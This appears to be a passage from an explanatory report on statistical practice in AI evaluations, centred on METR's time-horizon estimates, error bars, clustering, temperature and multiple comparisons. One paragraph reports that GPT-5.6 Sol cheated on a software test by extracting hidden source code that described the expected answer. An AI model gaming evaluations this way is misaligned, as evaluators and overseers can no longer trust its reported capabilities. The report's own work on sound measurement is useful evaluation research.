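Kwa's advice to ignore gaps of 10% or 20% between models still applies with paired comparisons. Miller recommends doing a power analysis before running a test, to estimate how many tasks it would take to detect such a gap. Suppose that each model's horizon has an interval of a factor of two in either direction, that the two models' errors correlate at 0.5, and that METR can add task families like the existing 79. METR would then need about 2,300 families in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20%.

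### General guidance on error bars

Many published AI evaluations have a more basic problem than METR's. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for comparing models, the field has largely reported scores without error bars. Scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

When evaluators do give error bars, they are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting this would make them 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

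One common cause is treating related questions as independent. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × (sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If a model tends to get a whole group right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. METR's bootstrap also accounts for clustering, by drawing task families before individual tasks.

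Evaluators also sometimes lower a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, so that repeated runs give the same results. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at the same question is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. With one attempt per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. With six attempts per question, it falls to 1/12 + 1/36, or 1/9, at the normal temperature but stays at 1/4 at temperature zero.

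Comparing many models creates another problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of models with an equation of the form

score = model effect + question effect + random error

Like pairing, the question effect accounts for some questions being easier for every model. With two models, the method gives Miller's results. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Claims about which of two models was better held up only after the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false positives on average. Searching METR's chart for pairs that look different carries the same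 risk.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a useful check, in which two samples from the same model are compared. The samples have no true difference between them, so a method that often finds one must be wrong. METR's data would allow a version of this check that splits each AI's six runs into two sets of three. This would test how the analysis handles random variation between runs, but not whether the tasks are representative.

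### What METR and AI developers publish

METR's results page links to its analysis code and raw data, which have made most of the outside criticism possible. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), for example, used 41,629 runs from TH1 and 24,008 from TH1.1 to study whether an AI's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. It computes its intervals by resampling task families. The paper is more explicit about its limitations than most evaluation reports, listing the assumptions behind the intervals, including that the spread in difficulty is the same at every task length, and stating that it did not correct for testing many models.

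METR's page also has a dated log of updates. The 3 March 2026 entry records the correction of the mistaken penalty in METR's curve fitting, but not how much each horizon changed. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 only eleven days earlier, so articles published between the two dates may give a longer horizon than the page does now. A quoted horizon should therefore come with its date and task suite.

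The chart omits some leading models. After adding Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. This policy is sensible for single results, but it could bias the trend if most of the withheld estimates are very long.

When METR tests a model before release, the developer often has some control over the published text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote a summary for the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final version. Both summaries disclose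 these arrangements. This doesn't show that either developer changed the findings, but readers can't compare the published text with the draft.

The Opus 5.5 summary shows how much such evidence can differ from a time horizon. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. It called the evaluation preliminary, focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policies. Five tasks can reveal important strengths and failures, but they are too few for a precise score. If a model passed four of five independent tasks, an exact 95% interval for its success rate would be 28% to more than 99%.

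Cheating left GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable horizon. METR reported that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold, but noted that the scaffold's prompts can affect the rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR still judged that the model was not far above the existing state of the art. Such a judgement can be more useful than a horizon that depends so heavily on the scoring rule, if METR explains the evidence for it.

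### What a report should state

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* advises reading a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, because it depends on the human baseline, the kind of task and the attempts available for each model. To judge a published horizon, a reader needs at least the following:

- **The number of tasks and families at each length.** For a strong model, the number of long tasks and of families among them matters much more than the total.
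- **The share of task lengths that are estimates, also by length.** In TH1.1 it is 29% overall but 84% for tasks of eight hours or more.
- **The number of runs per task and the reasons for excluding any.** METR often has to restart runs because software breaks. If an AI passes 50 of 100 runs and the evaluator drops ten of the failures as technical faults, its success rate rises from 50% to 56%. The exclusions are harmless only if the faults have nothing to do with how well the AI was doing.
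- **What the confidence interval includes.** METR's, for example, leaves out errors in the human times. A report that ranks models should also give intervals for the differences between them. Miller suggests a table with each difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two models' scores.
- **The treatment of cheating.** This means the definition, the rate for each model, the prompts that might have encouraged or discouraged it, and the horizon under each scoring rule.
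- **Results under other curves.** The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, for example, was several hours shorter with a slope shared by all models than with its own. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two further charts with any set of horizons. One shows how difficulty for AIs rises with human time, and the other shows each AI's predicted success rate at several task lengths. Kinniment and colleagues include a section on robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics in METR's November 2026 report.
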